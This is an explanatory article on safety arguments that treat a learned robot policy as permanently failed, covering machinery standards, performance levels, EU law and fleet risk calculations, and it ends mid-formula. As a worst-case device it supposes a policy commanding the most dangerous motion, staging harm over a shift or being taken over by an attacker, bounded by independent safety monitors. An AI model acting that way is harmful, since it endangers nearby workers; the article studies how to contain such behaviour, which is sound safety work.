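# Treating a learned robot policy as permanently failed in safety arguments

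## What does it mean to treat a learned policy as permanently failed?

Treating a learned policy as permanently failed is a conservative way to argue that a robot is safe enough to work near people. A learned policy is a trained model that turns sensor data and instructions into motion commands. An engineer making this argument assumes that the model commands the most dangerous motion available to it whenever someone could get hurt, and then tries to show that separate, much simpler equipment, such as a laser scanner wired to a stop circuit, still keeps the risk low.

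The practice behind this is older than neural networks. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how safety engineers usually separate the parts of a system that deal with hazards from the parts that do its everyday work, so that the parts needing the most scrutiny stay small. When a learned policy does the everyday work, nobody understands its inner workings well enough to vouch for it.

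### The policy and its interface

Many recent policies for handling objects are vision-language-action models, which start from a network pretrained on web images and text and learn to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the common form as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

where Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction in words, qₜ for the robot's readings of its own state, and Aₜ for a "chunk" of future actions that the robot carries out before, or while, the model computes the next chunk.

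What counts as an action depends on the robot. In SmolVLA, a small model of this type, a chunk has 50 steps of seven numbers each, with three to shift the hand, three to rotate it and one to work the gripper, according to *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026). The policy can act on the robot only through those 350 numbers. It can use them to swing a hand into somebody's face or drop a load on a foot, but it can't switch off a scanner unless somebody has built another channel for that.

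It is hard to show by testing alone that a learned policy rarely fails. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of performance in another. Demonstrating a very low failure rate also takes a long time. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. Supporting a rate of one failure per million hours by testing alone would therefore take something like a million failure-free hours, or 250 years for a robot that works 4,000 hours a year. A fleet would get there sooner if every robot ran the same version of the model under the same conditions. Engineers can test conventional software far less when they also use their knowledge of how it works, but Bloomfield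 and Rushby consider that kind of understanding infeasible for most learned components.

### The example robot

Take a wheeled robot with an arm that carries workpieces to machine tools and loads them, in aisles where people also walk. It runs 4,000 hours a year, about two shifts every working day. A learned policy drives the wheels and the arm. Beside the policy sits safety equipment that does not depend on it:

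- a safety laser scanner, which detects anything that enters a zone around the robot;
- a monitored speed limit, meaning that separate electronics measure the speed and react if it gets too high;
- a protective stop, which brings the robot to a standstill when the scanner or the speed monitor triggers it.

The zone and the speed limit make up the robot's envelope, the set of limits on position, speed, distance and force that the safety equipment enforces. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of arrangement a "virtual cage" and think it would suit many robots. It is much harder to build for a self-driving car, whose guard would itself need a learned model to tell what is on the road. A laser scanner does not need to recognise people, because it can treat every object in its zone as a person.

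### Safety functions, demands and failures

The vocabulary comes from machinery standards, and *Safety of machinery* (International Electrotechnical Commission, TS 63394, 2023) collects most of it. A **safety function** is something the control system does, to a specified level of reliability, to keep a machine safe or to prevent an immediate increase in the risk from a particular hazardous event. It usually uses a sensor for detection, logic to determine the response and a device to carry it out. In the example, these could be the scanner, a safety controller, and the contactors and brakes. Together they bring the robot into its **safe state**, which here is standstill.

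The IEC's basic definition of a **demand** is an event that causes the safety function to perform. For measuring how often demands occur, a note to the definition narrows this to events that would lead to harm if the safety function did not intervene. These may be rarer than activations of the safety function. Suppose the scanner stops the example robot forty times in a shift, but on most of those occasions the robot would have steered around the worker anyway, or the worker would have stepped aside. Those forty activations may include few demands, or none. From here on, "demand" is used in this narrower sense.

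A **dangerous failure** stops the safety function from acting when it should, or makes it less likely to act. For example, a scanner has failed dangerously if its output is stuck at "clear". If it halts the robot because of a speck of dust, IEC counts that as a safe failure, since it only interrupts production. The function's **PFH** is its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

Designers mostly talk in grades. The standard ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into **performance levels** (PL) from a to e, and writes PLr for the level that a risk assessment requires. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, gives the PFH range for each level:

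| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The performance level (PL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes, so an excellent controller cannot make up for a poor scanner. The protective stop on the example robot has PL d.

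**Credit** is the reduction in estimated risk that a safety argument claims for a component's good behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum, from arguments that claim full credit for learned components to a "pure" dependability view that claims none. Treating a learned policy as permanently failed belongs at the no-credit end. Machinery engineers will find this familiar, because the IEC already excludes the ordinary, non-safety parts of a machine's control system from the risk reduction, although how much credit the standards as a whole allow is more complicated.

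### The argument, step by step

1. The policy may issue any command that its interface can carry, at any time. Nothing about its training, test scores or record in service counts against this.
2. A hazard is reachable. The robot has the energy to injure someone, and a person is within range or can come within range. In the example, a worker walks down the aisle while the drives have power.
3. A demand is therefore assumed. If the policy may command anything and a person is within reach, then it may command the motion that injures that person, and only the safety function stands in the way.
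4. The safety function must act. It has to detect the approach or the excess speed and bring the robot to its safe state before contact.
5. Injury now requires the safety function to fail. The risk that remains is the risk of a dangerous failure, which the PFH describes.

Step 3 matters most, because it closes most of the gap between activations and demands. Nobody may exclude any of the forty stops in a shift on the grounds that the robot would have steered around the worker, since that would give the policy credit. A stop triggered by a stray pallet still does not count as a demand, because nobody is there to be hurt.

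Treating a learned policy as permanently failed takes a caution already found in normal practice to its limit. IEC notes that nobody really knows the demand rate for functions that protect people from machines. It puts the rate anywhere between once an hour and once a year, so it has designers assume "high demand", meaning more than one demand a year.

The argument can go wrong at steps 4 and 5, which both contain premises about the safety equipment. The sensor must be able to detect the hazard, and a scanner that watches for legs at floor level may miss a workpiece flying out of the gripper. The brakes must be able to stop the robot in time from whatever speed and posture the policy has put it in. Whatever makes the policy fail must not also disable the stop. If any of these premises is false, the PFH understates the risk, however pessimistic step 1 was.

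### Silent, random or as bad as possible

Definitions of failure differ. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. By that definition, a policy that puts a workpiece in the wrong machine has failed, even if it does no harm. The IEC defines failure as an item's loss of its ability to perform a required function, and adds that the concept does not apply to items that consist only of software, such as a learned policy. Calling a learned policy "permanently failed" is therefore a stipulation, and it needs to specify what the failed policy does.

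A failed policy might output nothing. Distributed computing researchers call this a crash or fail-stop failure, and *SafeMPI* describes it as the simplest to diagnose, because the output stops. If the example robot's policy went silent, the robot would finish the chunk it was executing and then, in most designs, stand still. An engineer who took "failed" to mean silent would therefore conclude that the robot is very safe and barely needs a scanner.

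Assuming instead that the failed policy issues random commands still understates the danger. Suppose each of the 50 steps in a chunk moves the hand a distance *s* in an independent random direction. The steps largely cancel out, so the hand typically ends up about √50 × *s*, or 7*s*, from where it began, whereas 50 steps in one direction would carry it 50*s*. A policy that has misread the scene is more likely to move steadily in one direction, reaching smoothly for the wrong place. An estimate based on random commands also needs a probability distribution for them, and nobody has one that fits the errors of a real policy.

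The remaining reading is that the policy issues the worst command its interface allows whenever a hazard is reachable. Only this one gives a bound, and the reason takes one line of mathematics. Let *c* be one complete way of commanding the robot over a shift, including how the commands respond to where people walk, and let *C* be the set of all the ways that the interface permits. Let *h*(*c*) be the probability that *c* leads to an injury with the safety functions in place. A real policy amounts to some set of probabilities *p*(*c*) over *C*, and its risk is

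Σ *p*(*c*) *h*(*c*) ≤ max *h*(*c*), taken over all *c* in *C*

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The right-hand side does not contain *p*. It is the same for a good policy, a bad one, one that somebody retrained last night and one that an attacker has taken over, so long as the interface and the safety functions stay as they were. Put the harm from silence on the right instead, or the average harm from random commands, and a real policy can exceed it.

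Here *c* is a whole shift of commands because a policy can do damage in stages. For instance, it could raise a heavy workpiece over a walkway while the aisle is empty, then release it when someone arrives. An analysis that chooses the worst command one instant at a time could miss such a sequence.

Distributed computing calls this type of failure "Byzantine". *From Byzantine Failures to Crash Failures in Message-Passing Systems* (2015) describes a Byzantine process as one that behaves arbitrarily, which may include crashing. The worst case for a robot likewise includes the policy sending no commands. If a gripper needs a continuing command to hold its load, stopping may be the most dangerous thing the policy can do, and the bound already covers that case.

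In *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, Powell (2004) explains that every argument about failures rests on an assumption about how things fail, and that the probability of this assumption holding in the real system (its "coverage") limits the dependability anyone can claim. The advantage of a harsher assumption is that it allows more kinds of failure, so it is at least as likely to hold as a narrower one that it includes. The assumption that a policy fails only by going silent could prove false in ordinary operation, whereas the assumption that it issues some command its interface allows can be false only if someone has described the interface wrongly.

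Powell also makes clear that permissive assumptions do not automatically produce more dependable systems, because they are harder to satisfy. By his figures, a system that must survive one faulty unit needs two units if faulty units stop, and four if they can behave arbitrarily. For a robot, permissive assumptions mostly lead to stops and slow driving rather than extra units.

### A device of argument

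Treating the policy as permanently failed is an assumption made for the safety argument, not a prediction of how the robot will behave. If the policy in the example issued the worst possible command all day, the robot would lurch towards every passer-by, stop, and load nothing, and the factory would soon return it. The people who make the argument generally expect the policy to work well, which is why they bought it, but they don't use that expectation as evidence.

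Researchers in distributed computing took the same approach for a practical reason. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* recounts that failures such as those from network congestion are extremely hard to describe with probabilities, and random Byzantine behaviour is even harder, so the field concentrated on algorithms that meet their specification without any such probabilities. A learned policy presents the same difficulty. Step 1 of the argument is better read as declining to assign a probability to a dangerous command than as claiming that the probability is 1.

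The resulting figure is an upper bound on the risk, provided that the premises about the safety equipment hold. The actual injury rate may be far lower. The figure also can't be used to compare policies, because a safe policy and a dangerous one get the same number if they have the same interface and safety functions.

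## Do safety standards and laws require this assumption?

Neither the main machinery standards nor EU law requires designers to treat a learned policy as permanently failed, but the standards come close by default. They generally start by giving a machine's ordinary controller no safety credit, then allow limited exceptions for designers who can justify some. Machinery engineers adopted this default long before robots ran on neural networks, because ordinary industrial controllers also suffer from wiring faults, electrical interference and software errors.

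### The risk graph

Designers who use ISO 13849-1 first have to determine how reliable each safety function must be, which the standard expresses as a required performance level (PLr). For some machines, a product standard sets the PLr. For the rest, Annex A of ISO 13849-1 offers a risk graph, a small decision tree for choosing it. According to DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the latest edition from the German accident insurers' association, the annex is "informative", which in standards means it is guidance, not a requirement.

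Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain the graph's three parameters in a handbook from IFA, the insurers' research institute:

- severity of injury, which is slight if the injury normally heals and serious if it is irreversible or fatal;
- exposure to the hazard, which is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and otherwise seldom, provided they spend no more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there;
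- the possibility of avoiding harm, which is either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible.

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | PLr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | Possible | a |
| Slight | Seldom | Scarcely possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Scarcely possible | c |
| Serious | Seldom | Possible | c |
| Serious | Seldom | Scarcely possible | d |
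| Serious | Frequent | Possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Scarcely possible | e |

In a shared aisle, the example robot could crush a worker against a machine tool, so the injury counts as serious. If people pass the robot every few minutes, exposure is frequent. The graph then gives PLr d if the robot moves slowly and leaves room to step aside, and the robot's protective stop meets that level. If the robot can move too fast for anyone to dodge, the graph gives PLr e, which the stop does not meet.

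The avoidance parameter already includes much of the pessimism of the permanently failed assumption. Hauke and colleagues tell designers to count only physical means of escape, not limits imposed by control components, because those components could fail. In their example, rollers turn towards the operator's hand and can't trap it while the controls work. But a control fault could reverse the rollers, which in the worst case would draw the hand in, so the designer has to consider that possibility.

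By the same reasoning, a designer cannot justify choosing "possible" for the robot on the grounds that the policy usually drives slowly near people. The choice depends on the highest speed the policy could command. The monitored speed limit may help, because Hauke and colleagues let designers assume that other protective measures, including further safety functions, work if they are independent of the control system.

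### A one-level reduction for low probability

ISO 13849-1 also lets designers consider the probability of a hazardous event. If they can justify rating it as low, they may reduce PLr by one level, but not below level a. CENELEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a technical report on the logic behind such methods, also treats this probability as a parameter separate from exposure and avoidance.

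Hauke and colleagues, writing about the 2015 edition, give two possible grounds for a "low" rating: reliability data, which they take to include data on the ordinary controller that runs the process, and the accident history of comparable machines. The first in effect gives credit to a component that nobody built as a safety device. This credit raises the highest permitted PFH about threefold for a function that would otherwise need PL d or c, and tenfold for one that would need e or b.

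They are plainly wary of it. They ask how likely a standard controller is to start a drive by mistake, and what a designer should make of a new component that has good reliability figures but no practical experience behind it. They also list the power supply, temperature, electromagnetic interference and software errors as factors that could make failures more likely than the data suggest. These concerns apply strongly to a learned policy because it has little history, its dangerous errors have nothing to do with worn-out parts, and retraining can quickly change its behaviour.

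Accident history looks like a more promising reason to reduce the PLr for a company with a large fleet, but Hauke and colleagues attach two conditions. The comparison machines must have identical risks, the same operating and safety concept and identical safeguards, and the reduced PLr must not fall below the level those machines already have. Suppose a thousand policy-driven robots with PL d stops have worked for years without hurting anyone. That record shows that the policy and the stop are safe together, but not that a lower-rated stop would have been enough, so it can't justify fitting the next thousand with PL c stops.

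The handbook's example is a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator's hands are regularly under a fast, heavy knife, so the graph gives PLr e. The level stays at e rather than dropping to d, even though accidents on comparable guillotines are rare, because those guillotines have PL e safety functions.

The 2023 edition keeps the reduction but makes it harder to use. DGUV reports that the standard now mentions the probability of a hazardous event only in passing, and that designers should normally rate it "high", meaning 100%. They may still lower PLr by one level where a low estimate is possible, but they should now justify and document the decision. The new edition no longer describes how to make this estimate, and ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk assessment, has little on the subject either, so DGUV can only refer readers to the previous edition for information.

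Assuming a probability of 100% is nearly the same as assuming that the policy has permanently failed. The difference is that the standard's avoidance parameter still allows for people who may see the robot coming and step out of its way. The 2023 edition is stricter about this too. Of the five factors it lists, any one of three can be enough to rule out avoidance: how fast the hazard develops, whether there is room to escape and whether the person can perceive the hazard. A policy that issues the worst command available would worsen all three, so to be consistent, a designer has to judge them at the edge of the envelope rather than from the robot's usual behaviour.

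### The limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, deals with the ordinary controller more directly. *AI at work* (2021), a review of technical standards for AI, traces ISO 13849 and its IEC counterpart for machinery back to this standard. Clause 7.5.2.4 of its first part covers controllers whose failures place demands on a safety function. If the designer does not want to build the controller itself as a safety-related system, four conditions apply. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces a summary of them that the IEC published in 2005:

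1. The designer must allow for a rate of dangerous failures in the controller above 10⁻⁵ per hour.
2. The designer must adequately demonstrate that the controller achieves the rate allowed for.
3. The designer must determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous ways in which the controller can fail.
4. The controller must be separate from and independent of all safety-related systems.

The first condition limits how much credit the designer can claim for the controller's reliability. However good the controller's record, the designer has to assume a dangerous failure rate higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour, which for the example robot is one failure in 25 years. That is the highest rate IEC 61508 accepts in a safety-related system, so claiming a lower one would mean claiming safety-grade reliability for a controller that wasn't built to safety-grade rules.

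The cap still allows a great deal of credit. If somebody comes within reach of the example robot every 15 minutes, a permanently failed policy could cause a demand 16,000 times a year, whereas a policy with 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour would cause one roughly every 25 years. The second and third conditions are harder to meet. Few learned policies have the kind of evidence needed to demonstrate the rate, and nobody can list all the ways a large neural network might misread a scene.

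Treating the policy as permanently failed avoids both difficulties. The designer assumes the highest possible failure rate, so there is no lower rate to demonstrate. The designer also doesn't have to list the policy's errors, because the analysis already includes every command the interface can carry. Only the fourth condition, independence, still needs evidence. The assumption is therefore one way to comply with the clause, and probably the easiest for a poorly understood policy, but the clause also allows the other way.

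### Why chemical plants give their controllers credit

The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, routinely counts its ordinary control system as protection. Engineers use layer of protection analysis, in which they list the independent safeguards that could stop an accident and multiply their failure probabilities. Suppose a failed pump threatens to burst a vessel once in ten years. If the control system fails to correct one such event in ten, and the safety function fails one time in a hundred, the vessel bursts once in 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 years. Without credit for the control system, the estimate is once in 1,000 years, and the plant would need a safety function that fails only one time in a thousand to get back to 10,000. IEC 61511, the industry's safety standard, limits the credited risk reduction to a factor of ten for a control system that does not itself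 meet the standard.

For machinery, IEC TS 63394 allows no credit for the ordinary control system and leaves out layer of protection analysis. Designers must keep the safety-related part separate from the rest of the control system, and they can't count the operator as a layer of protection. The IEC treats safety functions in machinery as the only risk reduction measure.

The IEC bases the distinction on how people and machines meet:

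| | Process plant | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| What safety functions mainly protect | The process | People |
| What operators know about them | Their design, the control system and the process in detail | They need no details of the design |
| How often demands occur | Perhaps once in several years | Assumed to be at least once a year |
| Time available to react | Much longer | Typically short |

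The argument is that a worker beside a machine has neither the knowledge nor the time to make up for a controller's mistake. It does not depend on machine controllers being less reliable than those in chemical plants. The argument applies equally to someone who meets a robot in an aisle, and a learned policy makes that person's position worse, because even its developers may be unable to predict what it will do next.

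TS 63394 is hard to reconcile with the one-level reduction in PLr. The IEC specification excludes the ordinary controller from "any kind of risk reduction", whereas ISO 13849-1 still lets designers argue for a lower PLr, and Hauke and colleagues accept the controller's reliability as part of that argument. Designers can still use the reduction because TS 63394 consists of guidelines and additional requirements and does not replace ISO 13849-1. But a designer who uses the reduction for a learned policy should expect an assessor to raise the conflict.

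### A spectrum of credit

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum, from full credit for learned components to none, that helps in comparing these rules. They illustrate it with a series of system designs. In the full-credit design, learned components perceive the world and choose actions, and nothing checks them. Adding a conventionally built backup guard that can override the learned components and does not depend on them moves the design to the no-credit end. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this arrangement viable for a vehicle that must stay inside a fixed boundary, and the example robot has the same structure.

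The designs in between add a further safety layer, which may itself use learned perception, between the policy and the backup guard. The safety argument can't rely on this layer, but the layer can reduce how often the guard has to step in. Nuclear power stations have long worked in a similar way with conventional software. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system guarantees the required level of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby think the limitation system almost certainly reduces demands on the shutdown system, which is valuable because emergency shutdowns are expensive. The safety target doesn't depend on that reduction.

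Similarly, a policy that steers around people triggers the robot's protective stop less often. The owner gets more finished work, although the safety argument doesn't rely on this behaviour.

TS 63394 gives an ordinary controller no credit. The one-level reduction in ISO 13849-1, the capped failure rate in IEC 61508 and the factor of ten in the process industry each give it a little, but far from full credit. To get full credit, a designer would have to make the policy part of a safety function and assess it as one, and standards bodies have been much more cautious about that.

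### What the standards on AI add

IEC 61508 calls its reliability grades safety integrity levels (SIL), and SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as PL d. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) cites two tables in the standard's software part that mark AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, because it may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. The paper also lists the nuclear standard IEC 60880 and the avionics standard DO-178C among those that ban AI at high integrity levels. DGUV reports that even the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

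These restrictions apply to AI inside a safety function. For AI outside it, standards bodies have mostly referred designers to conventional protection. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 overview of trustworthy AI, discusses machines that use AI, but *AI at work* found that the only safety-critical functions it refers to are classic ones such as light barriers. TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) covers machine learning in machinery "designed to act within specific limits" and describes how designers can consider the hazards in the usual risk assessment.

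The most detailed guidance so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing safety functions, and non-AI safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The example robot falls under the last of these. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs designers but does not set requirements.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into six levels according to their influence on safety functions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes the two extremes. At level A1, AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At level D, AI is not part of a safety function and does not affect one, because of "sufficient segregation and behavior control". Designers can use existing risk reduction measures at level D, even with a type of AI that existing techniques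 cannot verify, and the model may keep learning during operation. This is consistent with the bound in the previous section, which does not change when the policy is retrained.

The hydrogen researchers place their system at level D. Their model predicts how leaking gas will spread, to help operators understand the danger, while a separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic protects the plant. Level D is harder to justify for a robot policy, because the policy moves the machine. It affects how fast the robot is going when the brakes come on, what the robot is carrying and how often the stop has to act. Level C in TR 5469 covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and a policy belongs there unless the envelope ensures that the stop works whatever the policy commands.

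In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA criticised a draft of this scheme. They said its levels reflect AI's influence on the safety function but not the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A policy that moves a small gripper could therefore be assigned the same level as one that drives a two-tonne truck. Steimers and Bömer also thought IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI in functional safety, and they expected TR 5469 to become the basis for documents with more force.

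The successor, TS 22440, is unfinished and has three parts. ISO/IEC registered the first, on requirements, in May 2024. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes the second as guidance and again includes conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. The third gives examples and was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of voting and comments on April 11, 2026. A published report recognises the robot's arrangement and a draft specification covers it, but designers do not yet have a finished set of requirements.

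The early 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not add a requirement to treat the program that generates the robot's motion as failed. It did make the requirements for safety functions more explicit than in the 2011 edition, include earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, and add cybersecurity. The safety requirements concern functions such as stops and speed limits, so a manufacturer can meet them with a learned policy controlling the robot as long as those functions don't rely on the policy. For the example robot, ISO 10218 covers the arm better than the wheels, since driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

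### The EU Machinery Regulation and third-party assessment

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force, and it has no rules specific to machine learning.

Part A of Annex I to the new regulation includes two categories of product with safety functions that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches": safety components sold separately, and machinery with an embedded system of this kind. For both, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For machinery, this duty covers only the embedded system.

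Industrial robots as such are not on the list. A manufacturer who keeps the learned policy outside every safety function therefore avoids this third-party assessment requirement and can normally assess the robot's conformity internally. The manufacturer also does not have to settle whether a network that stops learning before delivery still counts as "self-evolving".

Some obligations remain for devices that detect people, such as the laser scanner, and for logic units for safety functions, which are listed in Part B of the same annex. Their makers need a notified body to assess them unless they apply harmonised standards (standards the EU has formally recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. The robot's manufacturer usually buys these parts already assessed.

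The regulation also prohibits self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, whether or not those systems perform a safety function. An envelope that stays in force whatever the policy commands is a strong way to meet the movement limit. It does less to keep the robot to its task, because a robot can do the wrong job without leaving its permitted area.

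These rules give manufacturers a legal reason not to rely on the policy in their safety arguments. Suppose a designer argues that the protective stop can be less reliable because the policy slows the robot near people. Under the regulation, the slowing then counts as a safety function because it serves to reduce a risk. If the policy also counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer may need a notified body to assess it.

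## How much risk remains when the policy gets no credit?

If the policy gets no credit, the remaining risk is at most the rate at which the safety function fails dangerously. The protective stop on the example robot has PL d, so it may fail dangerously up to once per million hours. At 4,000 hours a year, that is up to one dangerous failure per robot every 250 years. A company with 10,000 of these robots could expect up to 40 a year. In an aisle that people use every day, giving the policy credit would barely lower these numbers. Credit starts to matter when demands on the stop drop to around one a year or fewer.

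### Why the bound needs no independence

Take any period of operation. Let A be the event that the policy commands something dangerous while a person is within reach, and B the event that the safety function fails to act. An injury requires both, and

P(A and B) = P(B) − P(B and not A)

If the policy has permanently failed, A is certain and "B and not A" cannot happen, so the chance that both fail is P(B). If the policy fails only some of the time, the subtracted term, P(B and not A), may be positive, so the chance that both fail is at most P(B). This holds whether or not the two failures are independent.

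Giving the policy no credit avoids having to multiply its failure probability by the stop's. Suppose an engineer estimates that the policy makes a dangerous mistake on one approach in a thousand, and that the stop fails on one in a thousand. Multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail, but only if the two failures are independent. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) quote the statistician Kruskal's advice, "Do not multiply lightly," and say that such independence is probably rare.

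Multiplying the failure rates of the policy and the stop can understate the risk, usually because some situations are harder for both. Say that 1% of approaches are difficult, perhaps because the worker is crouching in dark overalls, and that the policy and the stop each fail independently on a tenth of the difficult approaches and never on the rest. Each then fails on one approach in a thousand overall, so the product is one in a million. But they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all approaches, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product. To correct the product, the engineer would need to know how strongly the difficulties overlap, which usually nobody knows. The no-credit bound is the stop's own failure rate, one in a thousand. This is ten times too high, but the engineer can calculate it without knowing the overlap.

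P(B) must be the probability that the stop fails under the conditions a permanently failed policy would create, which may be harsher than the designer expected.

### Littlewood and Rushby's inequality

An engineer may multiply probabilities in one case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) traces the idea to the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. Two systems there could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, and it was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The other was hard-wired and so much simpler that an engineer might claim its design contained no faults.

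Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means only that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it is used. Since the claim of perfection could be wrong, they assign the system a probability of imperfection.

They extend the analysis to systems in which a complex operational channel does all the work and a simple monitor steps in when that channel does something unsafe. The example robot has this form, with the policy as the operational channel and the safety function as the monitor. Their result is

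failure rate ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

- The failure rate on the left is how often the operational channel violates a safety requirement without the monitor detecting it.
- M₁ is the rate of such failures from mechanisms that the channel and the monitor share, such as a common sensor.
- F_A is the rate at which the operational channel violates a safety requirement, leaving out the failures already in M₁.
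- P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it has some flaw that could make it miss a violation, again leaving out whatever is in M₁. (The 1 marks missed violations. False alarms have a separate inequality.)

The inequality uses the monitor's probability of imperfection rather than its probability of failure because of the difficult situations described above. When the policy makes a dangerous mistake, the situation is probably difficult, so the monitor is more likely to fail too. But whether the monitor's design has a flaw doesn't depend on the situation, so a mistake by the policy is no evidence about it. For given values of F_A and P_B1, a mistake by the policy and a flaw in the monitor are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied. This approach relies on the very pessimistic assumption that an imperfect monitor misses every violation.

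Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻³ a modest and plausible value for P_B1. If the operational channel violates a safety requirement 10⁻⁵ times an hour, the product of the two is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

For a permanently failed policy, the inequality gives an unrealistic average. If somebody comes within reach of the example robot every 15 minutes, F_A is at least four per hour, and the product is 0.004 per hour, or 16 missed violations per robot per year. This average combines a 99.9% chance of no misses with a 0.1% chance of 16,000 a year, but no factory would keep running a robot whose stop never worked for long enough to reach that number.

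By definition, a perfect monitor's design can never cause a missed violation, whatever the policy does. So the chance that a flaw in the monitor's design ever causes one is at most P_B1, even if the policy has permanently failed. This bound holds for the whole fleet, because all 10,000 robots have the same design, so either all of them have such a flaw or none do. With P_B1 at 10⁻³, there is at least a 99.9% chance that none do.

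Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their model because they consider them better understood than design faults, small in comparison and easy to add. PFH, which is calculated from component failure rates, covers these hardware failures. IEC notes that engineers usually cannot precisely quantify resistance to systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or software. The 40 failures a year are therefore an allowance for parts that break. The designer also needs good grounds for believing that the stop was the right design.

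### What the performance levels mean for a fleet

| PFH | Where it falls | Failures per robot per year | Failures per 10,000 robots per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Upper limit of PL d | 0.004 | 40 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Boundary between PL d and PL e | 0.0004 | 4 |
| 10⁻⁸ | Lower limit of PL e | 0.00004 | 0.4 |

A factory with one robot might never have a dangerous failure of the stop. A company with 10,000 robots could have one every nine days at the highest failure rate PL d allows, or every three months at the highest rate PL e allows. The number of robots doesn't change the performance level, which describes one safety function on one machine.

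Each failure in the table stands for at most one accident. IEC explains that ISO 13849-1's method treats PFH as the rate of hazardous events and assumes that someone repairs the equipment once a test or an accident reveals the fault. Under that assumption, none of the 40 failures would cause a second accident.

A designer who has calculated the stop's actual PFH should use that instead of the limit, since it may be much lower. The table also covers only one safety function. If a failure of either the scanner's stop or the speed monitor's stop could lead to an injury, the designer should add the two rates, which could bring the total to 80. Adding them never understates the chance that at least one stop fails, even if the failures aren't independent. It counts shared parts such as the brakes twice, which overstates the risk.

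The result also depends on which hours are counted. IEC converts a useful life of 20 years into 175,200 hours, which is every hour of every year. If the safety equipment can develop faults while the robot is parked, the right multiplier is 8,760 hours per year instead of 4,000, and the figure of 40 rises to 88.

Finally, the policy can affect the PFH itself by wearing out parts. For components that wear, IEC gives the approximation

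λ ≈ 0.1 × C / B₁₀D

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures per hour, C is the number of operations per hour and B₁₀D is the average number of operations by which 10% of the components have failed dangerously. In IEC's example, a contactor with a B₁₀D of 1.3 million that switches once an hour has a rate of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸. Forty stops in an eight-hour shift would raise that to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. If the policy really did lunge at somebody every minute, and the robot restarted each time, the rate would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, and a single contactor would put the stop outside PL d.

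A designer who gives the policy no credit therefore can't estimate the number of stops from the policy's usual behaviour. One solution is to limit how often the robot may restart by itself, which caps C whatever the policy commands.

### When credit would change the number

Suppose the stop has a single channel, so that one fault is enough to disable it, and that the fault stays hidden until either a demand or a test reveals it. Let λ be the rate of these faults, D the rate of demands and τ the time between tests. If demands arrive at random and the test finds every fault, then

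hazard rate = λ [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

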